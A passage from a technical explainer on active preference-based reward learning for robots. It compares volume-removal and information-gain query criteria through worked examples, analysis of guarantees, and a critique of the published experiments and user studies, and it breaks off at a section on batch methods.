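Another possible explanation, unrelated to the optimiser, is that the 2018 paper replaces the softmax with a clipped likelihood, $\min(1, \exp(I\,w\cdot\psi))$. If the options are identical, $\psi$ is zero and this likelihood equals 1 for every candidate and either answer. Neither answer reduces the belief in any candidate, so the volume removed is zero, the lowest possible score.

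The theorem doesn't apply here because its proof assumes that the probabilities of the answers sum to 1. The clipped values for the two answers sum to $1 + \exp(-|w\cdot\psi|)$, which is 2 when the options are identical.

To see what this does to the four queries, convert the probabilities in the table back into reward gaps. The gaps are 0 for A, ±0.20 for B and ±2.94 for C. In D they are 3.89 for three of the candidates and −2.20 for the fourth. The early papers used the worst-case score, which comes out as follows:

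| Query | Worst-case score, softmax | Worst-case score, clipped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.24 | 0.22 |

With the clipped likelihood, volume removal ranks the four questions in the same order as information gain. It scores the kitchen robot's question 0.09 when the options are 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, and 0.45 when they are 2 and 8 m/s. An answer lowers belief only in the candidates that disagree with it, so a question scores well only if both answers have strong support among the candidates. Making the two options more different never lowers the score, which steers the optimiser away from identical clips. The faster-and-roomier question from the earlier example also scores zero, because the hurried person and the cautious person prefer the same trajectory.

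However, the clipped form can miss useful questions. Suppose every candidate prefers option one, half only slightly (a gap of 0.1) and half strongly (a gap of 5). Under the softmax, the person picks option two 24% of the time, and this answer would put 99% of the belief on the candidates with the slight preference. The clipped worst-case score is still zero, because the answer "one" removes nothing.

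### Which formula did the early robots use?

Whether Theorem 1 describes the 2017 and 2018 experiments depends on which likelihood went into the objective, and the texts leave this unclear.

Sadigh's dissertation has a chapter with the same title as the 2017 paper. The chapter writes the objective in terms of a function $f$, which it defines first as the softmax and then as the clipped form, introduced to speed up the search for the belief's peak. The algorithm listing uses the clipped form to update the belief, but the convergence theorem specifies the softmax. The theorem's proof describes the algorithm as maximising the smaller of the two answer probabilities, which is correct only if they sum to 1.

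One of Sadigh's caveats fits the clipped form better than the softmax. Sadigh warns in the dissertation that even the best available question might remove very little volume, because the set of feasible questions could be anything. This can't happen with the softmax. Sadigh requires both trajectories to start from the same scenario but doesn't require them to differ, so a question with identical options, which removes 0.5, is always available. However, Sadigh may simply not have considered identical options.

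The 2018 paper has the same ambiguity. It defines $p(I \mid w)$ as the softmax, approximates it with the clipped form to speed up sampling, and then uses the same symbol in the objective. It interprets the objective as choosing the questions with the highest entropy. That interpretation fits the softmax and would rank questions with identical options first. For batches, the paper requires the questions to differ from each other but doesn't require the two options within a question to differ.

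Theorem 1 clearly does apply to the score that Bıyık and colleagues define in 2019. They illustrate it with pairs of driving clips, chosen by volume removal, that are almost indistinguishable. This is what one would expect from the softmax version, whereas the clipped version would score such pairs near zero. (The pictures aren't conclusive. Late in learning, the remaining candidates agree about most things, so any question that divides them evenly will tend to have small reward gaps under either formula.)

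If the 2017 and 2018 robots used the softmax, the score they maximised had the flaw the theorem describes, and the ties and random pools largely explain why they still learned. If they used the clipped form, their score never rewarded identical options. Their good results would then be evidence for a different score from the one Bıyık and colleagues criticised, and an experiment in which information gain beats the softmax version wouldn't show that it beats the method those robots used.

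## What does information gain measure, and why does it favour questions people can answer?

The score that Bıyık and colleagues proposed in place of volume removal is the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the robot's belief. The robot computes how uncertain it is about the reward weights now and how uncertain it would be after each possible answer, and averages over the answers:

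$$I(w; q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q[H(w \mid q)]$$

Here $H(w)$ is the entropy of the current belief and $H(w \mid q)$ is its entropy after answer $q$. Unlike volume removal, this formula uses the belief after rescaling, so an answer that reduces every candidate's probability by the same proportion contributes nothing to the gain.

In the example with the hurried and cautious candidates, the belief starts with 1 bit of entropy. After the fast-against-roomy question, it has 0.57 bits if the person answers "fast" and 0.74 bits if the person answers "slow". Weighting these by the predicted probabilities of 0.444 and 0.556 gives an average of 0.66 bits, so the information gain is about 0.34 bits. The faster-and-roomier question leaves the belief at 50/50 whatever the answer, so its information gain is zero, whereas its volume removal score was 0.21.

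The formula averages over answers because a single answer can leave the robot less certain than it was. Suppose the robot starts out 90% sure that the person is hurried, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the person picks the slow trajectory, the robot's confidence drops to 70% and the entropy rises to 0.88 bits. But the person is more likely to pick the fast trajectory, which lowers the entropy to 0.12 bits. On average, the entropy falls by 0.12 bits, and this average reduction can never be negative.

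When the weights vary continuously, the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral, and its value depends on the units. A belief spread evenly over merging speeds from 20 to 30 mph has an entropy of 3.3 bits, but the same belief expressed in km/h has an entropy of 4.0 bits. Halving the range lowers both figures by exactly 1 bit, so the information gain is the same in any units.

### The same quantity from the answer's side

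Computing the entropy of a continuous belief from a set of samples is awkward. Fortunately, Bayes' rule gives a second form of the score that needs only the entropy of the answers. For any weights $w$ and answer $q$,

$$\frac{P(w \mid q)}{P(w)} = \frac{P(q \mid w)}{p_q},$$

where $p_q$ is again the predicted probability of the answer. Taking the logarithm of the left side and averaging over weights and answers gives the expected fall in the belief's entropy. Doing the same to the right side gives

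$$I(w; q) = \mathbb{E}_{w,q}[\log_2 P(q \mid w) - \log_2 p_q] = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(q \mid w)].$$

The first term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the predicted answer distribution. The second, the average answer noise, is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the robot knew the weights. Bıyık and colleagues call the first the robot's uncertainty and the second the human's. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but could if it knew what the person wanted.

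For the fast-against-roomy question, the predicted answer has an entropy of 0.99 bits. A hurried person's answer has 0.78 bits of noise and a cautious person's has 0.53, for an average of 0.65. The difference is 0.34 bits, as before. For the faster-and-roomier question, both terms are 0.53 bits, so the difference is zero.

The second form also splits the 0.99 bits of information in an answer into 0.34 bits about the person's weights and 0.65 bits about whether the person slipped on this occasion. Volume removal includes both parts in a question's score, while information gain subtracts the part about slips.

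The criterion is much older than its use in robotics. In *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) trace maximising the reduction in entropy to Lindley's work on experiments in 1956 and MacKay's on active learning in 1992. They also describe 2011 work in which Houlsby and colleagues used the criterion to learn a user's preferences, with a Gaussian process in place of a weighted sum of features. Pallone and colleagues analysed the criterion for questions in which a person chooses among a few options, under an answer model that differs from the softmax in an important way.

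### Computing the score from samples

Bıyık and colleagues replace both averages with averages over $M$ samples of the weights, which gives

$$I \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{q} \sum_{w} P(q \mid w) \log_2 \frac{M \, P(q \mid w)}{\sum_{w'} P(q \mid w')}.$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability of the answer under one sample divided by its average over all the samples. As an algorithm, the calculation goes like this:

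1. Draw $M$ weight vectors from the current belief. The robot uses the same samples for every candidate query.
2. For each candidate query, compute the reward of each option under each sample, and turn the rewards into answer probabilities with the softmax. This gives a table with $K$ rows, one for each answer, and $M$ columns.
3. Average each row to get the predicted probability $p_q$.
4. Multiply each entry $P(q \mid w)$ by $\log_2(P(q \mid w)/p_q)$, add up the results and divide by $M$.
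5. Ask the query with the highest total.

Query D from the four-candidate example illustrates step 4. Three candidates pick option one 98% of the time and the fourth picks it 10% of the time, so the robot's prediction for option one is the average, 76%. Each candidate's column measures how far that candidate's answers depart from the robot's prediction. For each of the first three, the two entries in the column add up to $0.98 \log_2(0.98/0.76) + 0.02 \log_2(0.02/0.24) = 0.29$. The fourth candidate's column adds up to 1.42, more than the other three together. The average of the four totals is 0.57 bits.

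Volume removal uses the same table and row averages, but it squares the $K$ averages and adds them up, whereas information gain takes a logarithm for every entry. With 100 samples and 500,000 pairs of trajectories, either score requires 100 million softmax entries, and information gain adds 100 million logarithms. For both, the computation per query grows in proportion to $K \times M$. This is what Bıyık and colleagues mean by calling the two equally complex "in order", though the running times can still differ by a constant factor.

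Sampling error is less of a problem here than it was for volume removal, where it broke ties in favour of the trivial query. The sampled formula is the exact information gain for a robot that believes the true weights are one of its $M$ samples, so it is never negative. A trivial query scores exactly zero under any set of samples, so it can't outscore a question that separates them. With 1,000 samples, the error lowers the estimate for a sharp question like C by about 0.0006 bits on average, out of a score of 0.71.

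### Scoring the four queries

In query A the options are identical, in B the candidates barely differ in their answers, and in C two candidates nearly always pick one option and two nearly always pick the other. Information gain scores the four queries as follows, in bits:

| Query | Entropy of predicted answer | Average answer noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
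| B | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| C | 1.000 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| D | 0.795 | 0.223 | 0.572 |

Volume removal tied A, B and C at 0.5 and put D last. Information gain puts C first and moves D up to second, with B far behind C and only just ahead of A. The robot can partly predict the answer to D, which lowers D's first term by about 0.2 bits, but D has the least noise of the four.

Bıyık and colleagues describe the trivial query as the global minimum of information gain. It is one of many minima, because any question that every candidate would answer with the same probabilities also scores zero. The trivial query's information gain stays at zero however many identical options it has, whereas volume removal gives ten copies of one clip a score of 0.9.

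Information gain also gives the kitchen robot's two questions different scores. If the reward again falls by 1 for every m/s away from the person's favourite speed, asking about 4.9 and 5.1 m/s has an information gain of 0.007 bits, while asking about 2 and 8 m/s has a gain of 0.76 bits. The robot would need to ask more than 100 questions of the first kind to learn as much as it expects to learn from one of the second.

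Information gain also gives the robot a way to choose its first question, which volume removal does not. When the belief starts out symmetric about zero, the predicted answer is 50/50 for every pair of trajectories, so the first term is always 1 bit and pairs differ only in their average noise. If the belief is also the same in every direction, the average noise depends only on the length of $\psi$ and falls as $\psi$ gets longer. The robot therefore first asks about the pair of trajectories whose features differ most.

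### Is it the logarithm or the second term?

Information gain uses logarithms where volume removal uses squares, and it also subtracts the noise. Changing one of these at a time would show which one fixes the problem.

Using logarithms without subtracting the noise leaves only the first column of the table above. This is uncertainty sampling, which ties A, B and C and puts D last, exactly as volume removal does. Now keep the squares and subtract the noise, measured in the same squared form:

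$$\Big(1 - \sum_q p_q^2\Big) - \mathbb{E}_w\Big[1 - \sum_q P(q \mid w)^2\Big] = \sum_q \mathrm{Var}_w[P(q \mid w)]$$

| Query | Volume removal | Average noise, squared form | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.095 | 0.405 |
| D | 0.365 | 0.074 | 0.290 |

The repaired score puts the queries in the same order as information gain. It measures how much the candidates disagree about each answer, so identical options get zero automatically. The fault in volume removal is therefore the missing second term. (The term had been on the page all along. The expression that slipped into the published proof of Theorem 1 in place of the real score, $1 - \mathbb{E}_w[\sum_q P(q \mid w)^2]$, is the average noise in squared form.)

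*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) describes an earlier simulation with similar results. It compared rules for choosing which pairs of lotteries to show a person to find out which of four economic theories describes the person's choices. The lotteries paid −$10, $0 or $10 with varying probabilities, and simulated people chose between them according to a softmax. Information gain did better than random questions. Uncertainty sampling, which has the logarithm but no noise term, identified the right theory significantly less often than random questions did, and so did generalized binary search, an earlier form of volume removal that assumes error-free answers.

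The best rule in that test, used by Golovin and colleagues, scored a question by how much it was expected to raise the sum of the hypotheses' squared probabilities, which reaches 1 when the learner is certain. When the candidates start out equally likely, this amounts to the repaired score with each variance divided by the predicted probability of its answer. It would also rank the four queries C, D, B, A, though with C barely ahead of D (0.203 against 0.199). The squared rule significantly outperformed information gain when each theory had fixed parameters, but information gain did marginally better when the parameters were uncertain.

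Subtracting the noise changes the ranking only if some questions are noisier than others. In the answer model that Pallone and colleagues use, each person has a true favourite among the options, and the chance of reporting a different one doesn't depend on how close the options are. If people press the wrong button 10% of the time on every question, the noise is 0.47 bits for every two-option question with distinct options. They can tell 4.9 from 5.1 m/s as reliably as 2 from 8, so both questions have an information gain of 0.53 bits. Under this model, information gain and volume removal would choose the same two-option questions.

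Information gain favours questions that people can answer because the softmax answer model makes answers noisy when the options are close in value. The criterion relies entirely on this model to determine which questions people can answer.

### What "easy" means

Bıyık and colleagues present information gain as a way of asking easy questions without adding a separate term for easiness. In the formula, a question is easy when the answer is predictable given the weights. This only partly overlaps with what a person would call easy.

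When one option is both faster and roomier, the question is about as easy for a person as a question can be, and it scores zero. When one option is faster and the other is roomier, the person has to give up one good thing for another, and the question scores 0.34 bits. The softmax depends only on the total reward gap, so it treats two nearly identical clips with a gap of 1 the same as two clips with that gap that differ greatly in several ways that almost cancel. People may find the second comparison much harder. The softmax also gives equal probability to overtaking on the left and on the right if no feature records the side.

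The noise term is also an average over all the preferences the person might have. With 2 and 8 m/s, most possible users have a clear favourite, but someone who likes 5 m/s would find the two equally good. Under the invented kitchen reward, moving the two speeds further apart always raises the score, so the best pair centred on 5 m/s is 0 against 10, at 0.763 bits. This is an odd question, because a robot moving at 0 m/s never reaches the plate, but the reward function doesn't rule it out.

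The robot does not always prefer the easiest informative question. Query C scores higher than D, even though D has less noise, because the answer to C is harder for the robot to predict. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person, and they suggest weighting the terms if a designer wants easier questions. Multiplying the noise term by a weight $\lambda$ gives uncertainty sampling at $\lambda = 0$ and information gain at $\lambda = 1$. D would score higher than C once $\lambda$ exceeded about 3.2, but the score measures what the robot expects to learn only when $\lambda = 1$.

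### Does greedy choice still come with a guarantee?

Earlier work on volume removal included a proof that asking the highest-scoring question each time is nearly as good as planning ahead. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed a similar result for information gain. Their Theorem 2 states that the robot's questions are at least $1 - \epsilon$ times as informative as the best sequence if the robot asks $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible queries and ignores sampling error.

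The proof is short. The information that a set of answers provides about the weights never falls when the set grows, and it is submodular. A theorem from 1978 by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher then gives the bound. The diminishing returns follow from the second form of the score. For a set $S$ of questions,

$$I(w; q_S) = H(q_S) - \sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{E}_w[H(q_i \mid w)].$$

The joint entropy $H(q_S)$ has diminishing returns because a new answer is easier to predict when more of the other answers are known. The noise terms add up, as long as each answer depends only on its own question and the weights.

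However, the 1978 theorem applies to choosing a set of questions before hearing any answers. The robot chooses each question based on the answers so far, so the proof for this case requires adaptive submodularity, which means that no earlier answer can increase a question's expected benefit.

Information gain fails this test. For example, the robot that is 90% sure the person is hurried might have two separate scenes that pose the same fast-against-roomy trade-off. Before any answers, the question about the second scene is worth 0.12 bits. Its value drops to 0.10 bits when averaged over the possible answers about the first scene, as submodularity requires. But if the person unexpectedly answers "slow" in the first scene, the robot becomes much less sure that the person is hurried, and the value of the second question rises to 0.28 bits.

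Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the claim in their 2020 follow-up, writing that information gain offers no such guarantee because it is "only submodular, but not *adaptive* submodular". Bıyık repeats this in the 2022 dissertation. Theorem 2 still holds for a questionnaire written in advance, if the designer builds it greedily, each time adding the question expected to contribute the most information. That questionnaire provides at least 63% as much information as the best one of the same length. Greedy choice may still work well for a robot that adapts its questions to earlier answers, even without the proof, though planning ahead beats it in some cases.

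How far the greedy method can fall short of the best plan depends on the noise. If people never make mistakes, information gain and volume removal pick the same two-option questions, because both are highest for the most even split. For this case, Golovin and colleagues cite a bound showing that the greedy method needs on average at most $\ln n + 1$ times as many questions as the best plan to single out one of $n$ equally likely candidates.

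They also constructed a noisy case in which greedy information gain does terribly. Translated into preferences, the case has 1,024 possible kinds of person. The person answers comparisons by pressing one of two buttons, and there is a 50% chance that they have mixed up the buttons and will answer every comparison backwards. If the robot knew whether the buttons were mixed up, it could identify the person with ten comparisons, each halving the possibilities. Until it knows, each answer to a comparison is equally likely for every kind of person, so comparisons give no information about the person's preferences. A check question with an obvious answer would reveal the mix-up, but it gives no information about preferences either. The only questions with a positive score are of the form "are you exactly type 37?", which the person answers without the buttons. A greedy robot therefore asks about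 the types one by one and needs more than 500 questions on average, while a robot that starts with the check question needs 11.

Golovin and colleagues proposed a greedy score that avoids this problem. A question scores higher for ruling out either member of any pair of hypotheses that the learner needs to tell apart, and the score is adaptive submodular. In the mixed-up-buttons case, their theorem guarantees that a robot using this score needs, on average, at most about 16 times as many questions as the best possible strategy. The greedy information-gain robot needs at least 46 times as many, and the ratio grows with the number of types.

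The trap works because one hidden fact, the state of the buttons, affects many answers at once. The robots' models in the preference-learning papers use the assumption that there is no such hidden fact and that each mistake is independent of the others given the weights. Under that assumption, a set of questions can't be worth more than the total of what each is worth alone, so a check question worth nothing on its own can't make the other questions more valuable.

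Pallone and colleagues showed that greedy choice can be optimal. If people err 10% of the time however close the options are, a two-option question can gain at most 0.53 bits. A robot that can construct any pair of options can always find one that splits its belief evenly and gains the full amount, so planning ahead can't improve on greedy choice. With the softmax, mistakes are independent, which rules out the mixed-up buttons, but they become more common as the options get closer, so the proof of optimality doesn't carry over.

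## Did information gain do better in experiments?

Information gain beat volume removal in every simulated task that Bıyık and colleagues tried in 2019, and people who answered both kinds of question found the information-gain ones easier. The researchers later withdrew their proof about adaptive questioning, so the case for information gain rests largely on these experiments. The simulations are large and strongly favor information gain, but the simulated people behave exactly as information gain assumes. The two user studies avoid that problem but are small, with 15 and 12 participants.

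### One hundred simulated people per task

The experiments used four tasks. One was an abstract linear system, whose six state values served directly as features. Driver was the familiar driving task. In Tosser, a robot throws a capsule towards baskets, and the features are how far and how high the capsule goes, how often it flips and how close it lands to a basket. In Fetch, a simulated arm reaches for a goal past an obstacle.

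For each task, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 random weight vectors of length 1 and simulated a person with each. Each question was a pair of trajectories, which the robot chose from the same pool of 500,000 pairs under both criteria. The robot also used the same answer model, so only the score it used to choose questions differed.

Alignment rose significantly faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks. The standard errors over the 100 runs are barely visible on the plots, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

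The researchers also counted wrong answers, meaning those where the simulated person picked the trajectory with the lower true reward. They did this for strict queries, where the person has to pick one of the two trajectories, and for weak queries, which also offer "About Equal". The averages per run were:

| Task | Strict, volume removal: wrong | Strict, information gain: wrong | Weak, volume removal: wrong / "About Equal" | Weak, information gain: wrong / "About Equal" |
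|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 / 11.4 | 1.1 / 6.3 |
| Driver | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 / 11.0 | 1.7 / 9.0 |
| Tosser | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 / 10.7 | 1.3 / 8.8 |
| Fetch | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 / 11.3 | 1.6 / 9.1 |

With strict queries, information gain cut wrong answers by 53% in the linear system and by 31% to 41% in the other tasks. But some questions were still hard, and in three of the four tasks simulated people answered "About Equal" about nine times per run.

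Most of the reduction came in the early questions, as the formulas predict. Only information gain favors starting with a pair of very different trajectories, and late in learning the useful questions tend to be hard whichever score is used. Avoiding mistakes early also helps because the robot uses the first few answers to choose all its later questions.

### Random questions were nearly as easy

Bıyık and colleagues report that information gain was only "slightly better than uniformly random querying" on wrong answers. So volume removal produced harder questions than pairs picked at random from the pool.

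Two random trajectories usually differ a lot, and the simulated person can often tell which is better. Volume removal tends to avoid such pairs and select near-ties, whose answers the robot can't predict.

The wrong-answer counts therefore show that volume removal has a defect that information gain lacks, but they don't show that information gain is especially good at finding easy questions, since a robot can get those without extra effort.

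Easy questions can also be useless, like the one where the first trajectory is both faster and roomier. A robot that asks random questions may therefore get few wrong answers and still learn slowly. Plotting alignment for random questions would test this, but the published curves compare only information gain and volume removal. They don't show how many questions information gain saves over asking at random, which is arguably what a designer most needs to know before accepting the extra computation. The 2020 follow-up repeats the simulations but leaves out the remark about random questions.

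### What the "About Equal" button changed

Weak queries helped both criteria. They helped volume removal a lot, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the trivial query no longer being the best possible question.

That is true, but only by a small margin. In the answer model, a threshold sets how large a reward gap has to be before a person reliably notices it. With the threshold at 1, as in the experiments, someone who sees two identical clips answers "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each clip 27% of the time. The expected volume removal for this question is 0.642, slightly below the limit of 0.667 for a question with three possible answers.

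In query C from the four-candidate example, two candidates nearly always pick one option and the other two nearly always pick the other. With the "About Equal" button added and the same reward gaps of ±2.94, its volume removal is only 0.589, because the robot expects few "About Equal" answers, which makes the response easier to predict. A robot using volume removal would still choose the identical clips over query C, even though the identical clips have an information gain of 0 bits and query C has 0.76 bits. This is consistent with the experiments, where information gain kept a significant lead with weak queries in all four tasks.

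Weak queries might speed up learning because people make fewer forced errors, or because "About Equal" is informative in itself. To separate the two, Bıyık and colleagues reran the simulations with the robot discarding every "About Equal" answer. Learning slowed in Driver, Tosser and Fetch under both criteria, so the robot had been learning from those answers. In the linear system, discarding them made very little difference.

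### Searching without a pool

A fixed pool could have distorted the comparison, because it removes the local peaks that Bıyık and colleagues had credited with keeping volume removal from trivial queries. They repeated the test with continuous optimisation in Driver, Tosser and the linear system. They left out Fetch because optimising its long sequence of controls would have taken too long. Information gain again did better, with both strict and weak queries, so any protection that local peaks give volume removal wasn't enough to close the gap.

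### How much the simulations can show

The simulated people suit information gain in two ways. They answer according to the same model that the robot uses to decide which questions are noisy. The experimenters also drew the people's weights evenly from all directions, which matches the robot's starting belief. A question's information gain therefore equals what the robot should expect to learn from the answer, apart from sampling error. The simulations show that greedy choice works well despite the missing guarantee. They also show that volume removal wastes questions even when its model of the person is correct, but they don't test whether that model describes real people.

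The size of the advantage also depends on how often the simulated people make mistakes. Bıyık and colleagues scaled each feature to have a variance of 1 under random actions. If the features are uncorrelated and the reward gaps roughly follow a bell curve, a person with weights of length 1 picks the worse of two random trajectories about 27% of the time. If every reward were ten times larger, the error rate would be about 4%. Information gain would then have very little answer noise to subtract for most pairs, so the two criteria would agree more often, at least early on.

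The simulations measure learning only by alignment, which errors can lower even when they don't affect behaviour. For example, if staying in the lane already keeps a car straight, the car could drive the same way even with a wrong estimate of how much its owner cares about heading.

Bıyık and colleagues also tested only the softmax version of volume removal, so we can't tell from their results whether information gain would beat the clipped version.

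### What people thought of the questions

In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about Driver and Tosser, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features, which the researchers described in plain language to encourage consistent answers. Each person then answered 30 strict queries per task, 15 from each criterion, in random order and without knowing which criterion had produced each one. The researchers simplified the Fetch task by dropping the speed feature and having the arm move directly to its final position.

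After every question, participants rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 to 7. They gave information-gain questions significantly higher ratings in all three tasks (p < 0.005).

These ratings are the most direct evidence that information gain produces easier questions, because they don't depend on the softmax. People generally didn't struggle with comparisons that were clear-cut under the model.

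The p-value may make the result look firmer than it is. Bıyık and colleagues used a two-sample t-test, which doesn't account for the same people rating both kinds of question. If they entered every rating separately, the Driver and Tosser tests each compared 225 ratings with another 225, treating 15 ratings from one person as if they came from 15 people. A difference of only about 0.27 standard deviations would then be enough for p < 0.005. If they averaged each person's ratings first, the test would have been less sensitive than a paired one, and the result would be stronger than it looks. They don't report which they did.

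Participants also said whether they could tell the two options in each question apart. Volume removal produced several questions per person where they couldn't, while information gain largely avoided such questions. This time the researchers used a paired test, and the difference was significant for Driver (p < 0.05) and Tosser (p < 0.005) but not for Fetch.

This result shows that the failure in Theorem 1 happens in practice. The user studies used the same settings as the simulations, with questions drawn from a large pool of random pairs, and very few such pairs are nearly identical. People probably overlook some larger differences too, but several indistinguishable pairs in 15 questions is far more than chance would produce, so these pairs were being chosen because they scored highly.

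### Did the robots behave better?

At the end of the Driver and Tosser sessions, participants saw two more trajectories. Trajectory A was the best according to the weights learned through information gain, and trajectory B was the best according to those learned through volume removal. Participants rated the statement "Trajectory A better aligns with my preferences than trajectory B" from 1 to 7, and on average they favoured A in both tasks (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this step for Fetch, again because optimising the trajectories would have taken too long.

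This is the only measurement in the comparison that tests what a user would care about, which is whether the robot ends up doing what they want. It doesn't depend on the true weights or on alignment. The result also suggests that the easier questions were still useful.

This evidence is thin, however. Each of 15 people gave one rating per task, so an average about 0.55 standard deviations from the midpoint is enough for p < 0.05. The wording may also have favoured information gain, because people tend to agree with statements put to them and, as Bıyık and colleagues describe the survey, agreeing always meant preferring information gain. If they didn't swap the labels for some participants, this tendency could explain part of the preference.

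The user studies also didn't include random questions. In the simulations, random questions were nearly as easy as those chosen by information gain, and the same might be true for people. The human data support information gain over this form of volume removal, but they don't show whether people would notice a difference between information gain and random questions.

### Starting from a demonstration

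Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, tried to improve poor questions while keeping volume removal. Their system, DemPref, forms the robot's starting belief from one or more demonstrations and then asks comparison queries. People preferred training a Fetch arm with DemPref, which took about 30 minutes of their time, to training it by demonstrations alone (p = 0.0201).

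In simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions gave the robot the same alignment as 30 questions alone in Driver and 35 in a lunar-lander task. Three demonstrations did better than one in the lunar lander and early on in Driver, but worse in Fetch, where good demonstrations are harder to produce. Palan and colleagues ran each condition only eight times. Every condition used volume removal, so the results show how much a good starting belief helps, but not whether information gain would have done better from the same start.

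They also noticed that volume removal sometimes produced two trajectories that were both irrelevant to what the person wanted, so they kept the demonstration as a third option. The person ranked all three trajectories, and the winner replaced the demonstration in the next question. Starting from a poor demonstration, 10 of these questions worked as well as about 20 ordinary ones in the lunar lander and far better than 25 in Driver. With a good demonstration, the benefit was smaller, and in the lunar lander it wasn't statistically significant.

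Part of DemPref's gain comes from asking for more information in each question. Ranking three trajectories worked as well as picking the best of five. This makes sense because a ranking of three has six possible answers and can carry up to 2.58 bits, while a choice among five can carry up to 2.32 bits.

In the DemPref paper, Palan and colleagues blamed the irrelevant questions on local peaks, where the optimiser gets stuck. A few months later, a paper with three of the same authors said that volume removal works only because of local peaks. Palan and colleagues also described volume removal as trying to make the options as diverse as possible, which is hard to reconcile with a score that is highest for identical clips. Their description would fit the clipped likelihood, which they introduced as an approximation just before defining the score. This is another hint that the early robots may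 not have used the formula that Theorem 1 applies to.

In the 2020 follow-up, Bıyık and colleagues recommend starting with demonstrations and then choosing questions by information gain, and they prove that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. They checked the order in 100 simulated runs per task, with one demonstration and 15 weak queries. Alignment was consistently higher when the demonstration came first, but the differences were small. Having a demonstration at all made a much bigger difference, especially in the first few questions. The test favored demonstrations, because each simulated demonstration was the best trajectory in the pool for that simulated person.

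The 2020 paper's two user studies are the DemPref study and the 2019 comparison reported again, with the same numbers of participants and the same results, so they are not replications. Neither study tested the combination that the paper recommends, which is demonstrations with information-gain questions. The people who gave demonstrations answered questions chosen by volume removal, and the people who answered information-gain questions gave no demonstrations.

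### Evidence from outside the comparison

According to the APReL paper by Bıyık and colleagues, Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer also found that volume removal tends to show people very similar trajectories, and in 2019 they proposed a criterion based on disagreement between candidate weights to overcome this. Their work is further evidence of the problem, but it doesn't show whether information gain is the best solution. The direct comparisons in the 2019 and 2020 papers come from one overlapping group of authors, who proposed the winning method. The 2020 paper lists its small number of baselines as a limitation.

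Dylan Losey, one of those authors, later helped to identify a drawback of information gain. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) argues that informative questions often strike onlookers as arbitrary and misleading. For example, a robot that is putting away dishes may already know where each one goes, but its next question is about whatever it is still unsure of, and the options can make it look as though it has learned nothing. The ease ratings couldn't have picked up this problem, because a person could find every question easy and still come away with the wrong idea of what the robot knows.

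In *Here’s What I’ve Learned*, Habibian and colleagues choose questions both to learn from the person and to reveal what the robot has learned so far. In simulations, online surveys and in-person studies, robots balancing the two goals learned as quickly as state-of-the-art baselines and kept people better informed.

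## How are several questions chosen at once?

A robot that chooses its questions one at a time makes the person wait after every answer while it draws new samples of the reward weights and searches for the next question. In the 2018 experiments of *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, this took between 79 and 189 seconds on average, depending on the task. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore extended volume removal to batches. Their robot picks ten questions and asks them all before updating its belief, which cut the average time per question to between 3.8 and 5.7 seconds.

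In the ball-tossing task, computing 150 questions one at a time would take 6.2 hours (149 seconds each), while computing them in batches would take about 10 minutes. Several people can also answer the questions in a batch at the same time, provided they want roughly the same thing from the robot.

A robot that works in batches usually needs more questions to learn the same amount, because it chooses every question in a batch before it has the answers to any of them. In a batch of ten, the first answer may already settle the tenth question.

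### How much of the saving comes from batching?

In the 2018 timings, the two robots differed in how they found questions as well as in how many they chose at once. The one-at-a-time robot built each question by continuous optimisation, while the batch robot searched a fixed pool of 500,000 ready-made pairs of trajectories. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that this could bias the comparison.

Their figures roughly separate the time saved by switching to a pool of pairs from the time saved by batching. The simplest batch method takes the ten highest-scoring pairs, so it spends nearly all its time drawing samples and scoring the pool. In the ball-tossing task it averaged 4.1 seconds per question, or 41 seconds per batch. A robot that searched the same pool afresh for every question would need about 41 seconds each time. Switching to the pool therefore explains the drop from 149 seconds per question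 to about 41, and batching explains the drop from 41 to 4. In the driving task, the three times are 79, 54 and 5.4 seconds.

Increasing the batch size soon stops saving much time. Suppose the robot needs 40 seconds to prepare each batch and the person needs 10 seconds to answer each question. With $b$ questions in a batch, each question takes $10 + 40/b$ seconds, which is 50 seconds when questions are asked one at a time, 14 in batches of ten and 10.8 in batches of 50. Batches of ten save time unless the robot needs more than 3.6 times as many questions as it would one at a time. Going from ten to 50 saves time only if the robot needs less than 30% more questions.

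Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them, because early answers teach the robot the most.

### Why the ten best questions make a poor batch

Both scores change smoothly with the feature difference $\psi$, so small variations on the top-scoring pair of trajectories score almost as well. A pool of 500,000 pairs contains many such variations, so the ten highest-scoring questions can be nearly identical.

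Query C from the four-candidate example separates the first two candidates from the last two, with answers that are 95% reliable, and has an information gain of 0.71 bits. A second question that separates the first and third candidates from the second and fourth, with the same reliability, adds another 0.71 bits. If the robot repeats query C instead, the second answer adds only 0.17 bits, and it adds those only because the first answer might be a mistake.

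A good batch needs questions that are informative individually and different from one another. Finding the best batch means scoring every combination of questions, and there are far too many to try, so Bıyık and Sadigh proposed four approximations.

### The four methods of 2018

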